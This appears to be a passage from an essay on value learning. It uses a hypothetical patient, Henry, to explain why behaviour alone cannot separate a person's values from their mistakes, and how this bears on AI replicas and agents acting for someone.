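That conclusion could be badly wrong. Let *s* be the discomfort that a tablet's side effects cause him, *h* the value he puts on the protection it really gives, and *w* the share of that protection he believes in. If skipping is worth 0, taking a tablet seems to him to be worth *wh* − *s*. Two quite different men fit the 100 mornings:

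| | Dislikes side effects | Misjudges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort, *s* | 2.4 | 2 |
| Value of the protection, *h* | 1 | 6 |
| Share of it he believes in, *w* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Apparent value of taking a tablet, *wh* − *s* | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Chance that he skips it | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that he would skip it if he knew the real risk | 80% | 2% |

The man who dislikes side effects understands the risk and accepts it. An assistant might help him ask his doctor for a different drug, but it would have no mistake to correct. The man who misjudges the risk cares three times as much about the protection as about the discomfort, but he thinks the tablets are only a tenth as effective as they are, so he needs the facts. A replica of either man would skip the tablets as often as he does and get a perfect score on a test of fidelity.

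Henry's letters might help, but either man could have written "I binned mine and never felt better". The assistant would learn more by seeing what Henry did after a doctor explained the risk. If he started taking the tablets, he had probably misjudged the risk. But this inference assumes that he changed his mind because he learned something, not because the doctor wore him down.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

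More observation would seem to be the obvious remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of it is enough. They supposed that an AI system already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so that it has nothing left to observe. They then described the person by a reward function *R*, which states what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. If π is the person's complete behaviour, an explanation of it is any pair for which

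*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and always produce π. So Henry's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values, provided that he makes the right mistakes in pursuing them. Three of the explanations that fit are absurd:

- Henry values nothing and acts entirely from fixed habits.
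- Henry values exactly what he does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- Henry values the opposite of everything he does, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Faced with such possibilities, scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. All three absurd explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Given any correct explanation of Henry, a program can run the planner on the reward function to produce his behaviour, then turn that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations with a few extra lines, such as "whatever he does is what he wants".

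A believable explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of each mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their values would have to specify the size of this effect for every product and person, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A rule of picking the simplest explanation would therefore tend to select an absurd one over the believable one.

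Simplicity is also no help in distinguishing an explanation from its reverse. One explanation of Henry's behavior is that he values his health and misjudges the risk. Reversing both what he values and how he pursues it gives another, in which he values ill health but pursues it so perversely that he behaves in exactly the same way. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length, but a system that acted on the reversed values would try to make him ill.

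The proof that any values can fit any behaviour needs no special assumptions, but the claims about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann also say that their case for the complexity of believable explanations is mostly qualitative. Still, the mirror image alone shows that simplicity won't solve the problem.

People still manage to understand one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that others usually want to avoid pain, or that what someone says calmly about their own regrets is usually true. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to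 be from what is without a further premise.

Asking Henry would help, but only if the system also assumes that his answers are evidence of his values and not just more behaviour to explain. People's accounts of themselves also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. A builder with 30,000 of Henry's messages would still have to decide which of the statements in them about his values to believe.

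### Modelling particular mistakes

One way forward is to model the specific kinds of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random will predict the next cigarette very well but infer that the smoker wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues instead built models that allow for false beliefs and giving in to temptation.

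They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by *d* shrinks to 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the same person will want the $100 immediately.

Impatience could also explain why Henry skips his medicine in the mornings. The side effects come today, but the protection may matter only years later. If *k* is 1 per year and the benefit is nine years away, its value to him shrinks to a tenth, the same factor as for the man who misjudges the risk. The chance of skipping is again 80 per cent. But an impatient Henry already believes the doctor, so he needs a way to make today's choice easier, and more information would not help.

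Other behaviour can distinguish the two. Evans and colleagues imagined people looking for lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour makes sense if she prefers the café and knows that she would give in. Similarly, if Henry had asked his daughter to put the tablets beside the kettle, that would suggest he wanted to take them and didn't trust himself to, because he would have had no reason to ask if he thought they were useless.

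In another example, someone chose doughnuts on two of three trips. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred a preference for doughnuts. The model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the third trip included a detour like Beth's. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought that the person preferred the café. With a margin of 7 points, that result is consistent with an even split, but it shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what that person values most.

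The gain is real, but it comes from assumptions that Evans and colleagues supplied. They decided that temptation is an error and that the values to serve are those the person has before a reward comes close. They checked the results against other people's intuitions and named finding a better standard as a priority for future work. Their approach relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary two years later, so it does not refute that proof.

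The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that listing human mistakes is the hard part of the problem. He considers an easy version, in which a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to work out roughly what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this version is still unsolved outside narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and simple assumptions about error are good enough. Those assumptions probably aren't good enough for running a company or designing a city.

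AI developers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano points out that this can't solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates the person. To do better than Henry, a system needs to know which parts of his behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of Henry's errors "the main affair". Developers can't choose it by predictive accuracy, because the accounts of Henry's mornings all predict his behaviour equally well.

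A replica that runs on a commercial language model already has a rough, implicit error model, which comes from assistant training. When a replica leaves out Henry's sarcasm, the company's view of a bad answer has replaced his. He might have agreed that the advice about the pills was a mistake, but he probably wouldn't have said the same of the sarcasm.

### What a better-informed Henry would want

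Philosophers have tried to define a mistake without imposing someone else's values. The American philosopher Peter Railton proposed in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids. Such theories are called ideal-adviser theories because the imagined version advises the real person rather than choosing for itself. The adviser knows all about medicine and wouldn't need a doctor, but would tell Lonnie to see one.

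On this theory, an informed Henry who cared that much about his health would tell the real Henry, who misjudges the risk, to take his tablets. If the real Henry disliked the side effects more than he valued the protection, the adviser would have nothing to correct. The theory may also explain the fear of needles, since a fully rational patient would not let a moment's fear outweigh years of life.

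David Sobel raised difficulties for such theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare the lives open to Henry, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live. But some lives depend on not knowing about others. Somebody who has lived in a big city can't fully appreciate what it is like to live contentedly in a village and know nothing else. If the adviser lived through the lives one after another, each would affect how he experienced the next. If he forgot each before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, the shock might leave him unable to judge. Sobel also suggested that the adviser might see the real person's limited life much as we see severe brain damage and conclude that the person would be better off dead, which would make the adviser dangerous to consult about CPR.

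In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asked why real people should listen to a fully informed version of themselves. Taking in that much information would change someone's character, and different ways of taking it in might produce different people. Henry could reasonably say that a patient, learned man who understands every possible life is someone else, and that he sees no reason to obey that man. His family could object to a replica of that man for the same reason.

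A more modest version avoids much of this. The family could ask what Henry would have wanted if he had known the one or two facts that matter to the decision, such as the risk of another stroke, rather than imagine a Henry who knows everything. They could at least look for evidence in how he reacted when he learned similar facts. This wouldn't show which of his feelings were mistakes, but it would leave less room for other people to substitute their own wishes for his.

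In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to everyone, asking what a very powerful AI should aim for. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises his answer as what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would predict these wishes for humanity as a whole and act on those that converge. In a simple case, a man asks for one box because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in another box. The AI should work out that he wants the diamond.

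The simple case is easy because the man has a clear goal and has made a factual mistake about how to reach it. Henry's contempt for immigrants is harder. Knowing more might have removed it if it came from false beliefs about crime, but might have changed nothing if he just disliked foreigners. The condition "more the people we wished we were" would help if he was ashamed of his contempt, but not if he was proud of it. Growing up among the people he despised might have changed him completely, but the resulting man would have had a different life.

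Nobody can check such a prediction, so whoever makes it has a lot of freedom. In the true-self experiments, people tended to attribute behaviour they approved of to someone's deepest self. Henry's daughter would probably predict that he would have become tolerant, while her brother would predict a better-read version of the man he was. Labelling the result "what Henry would have thought if he had known more" would make it sound more rigorous than ordinary softening, but it would be no better supported.

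LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. The article lists two main problems: such a program would be very hard to write, and human values may not converge even after all this reflection.

### Portraits and agents

Building a replica that portrays someone, or an agent that acts for someone, requires a theory of mistakes. The replica's builder has to decide whether Henry's outburst in March 1998 was typical of him or happened because he had slept badly, and whether his apology the next day expressed his real view. The agent's designer has to decide whether he skipped his tablets because of his values or because he misunderstood something. Neither can settle these questions by fitting a model more closely to his behaviour. Both have to rely on assumptions about what people are like, and his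 family can reasonably ask to see them.

But a portrait can keep mistakes that an agent should correct. Henry's letter about the pills is part of who he was, and a replica that quotes it with a warning tells his family something true. An agent that ordered his medicines would have no such reason to repeat the mistake. If Henry wanted to stay healthy, cancelling the prescription because he would have done so would defeat his purpose, so an agent that understood him better would imitate him less on this point.

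A portrait can also leave a question open for Henry's daughter, by showing her one letter in which he wanted to live at any cost and another in which he dreaded ending up like his friend. An agent deciding for him in a hospital can't do that, because the doctors either attempt CPR or they don't. It therefore needs a rule for when the evidence is weak, and Henry's record can't provide one. An agent that serves a living person can often put off the decision and ask. If it can't ask, it should prefer reversible options, such as a trial of treatment that doctors can stop later.

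The biggest difference concerns other people. Substituted judgement covers only the patient's own treatment, but an agent with wider powers would constantly make decisions that affect others. Suppose it let out Henry's spare flat and had learned, correctly, that he would never have accepted an immigrant as a tenant. This view might truly reflect his values, since he might have held it calmly, known the relevant facts and defended it to the end. The agent should still not act on it, because the applicants have a claim to fair treatment that does not depend on what Henry valued.

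Learning one person's values more accurately can't solve this, because inaccurate learning doesn't cause the problem. Combining many people's values, as Yudkowsky proposed, would at least give the applicants a say. But if those values conflict, the designers need a rule for settling disputes fairly, and they can't infer that rule from anyone's behaviour either.

In the consent schedule he might have completed, Henry barred his replica from speaking for him about anyone's care or money. That was wise, since his family can keep the letter about the pills in the replica, where anyone may read it, and still refuse to give the replica any say in prescriptions.
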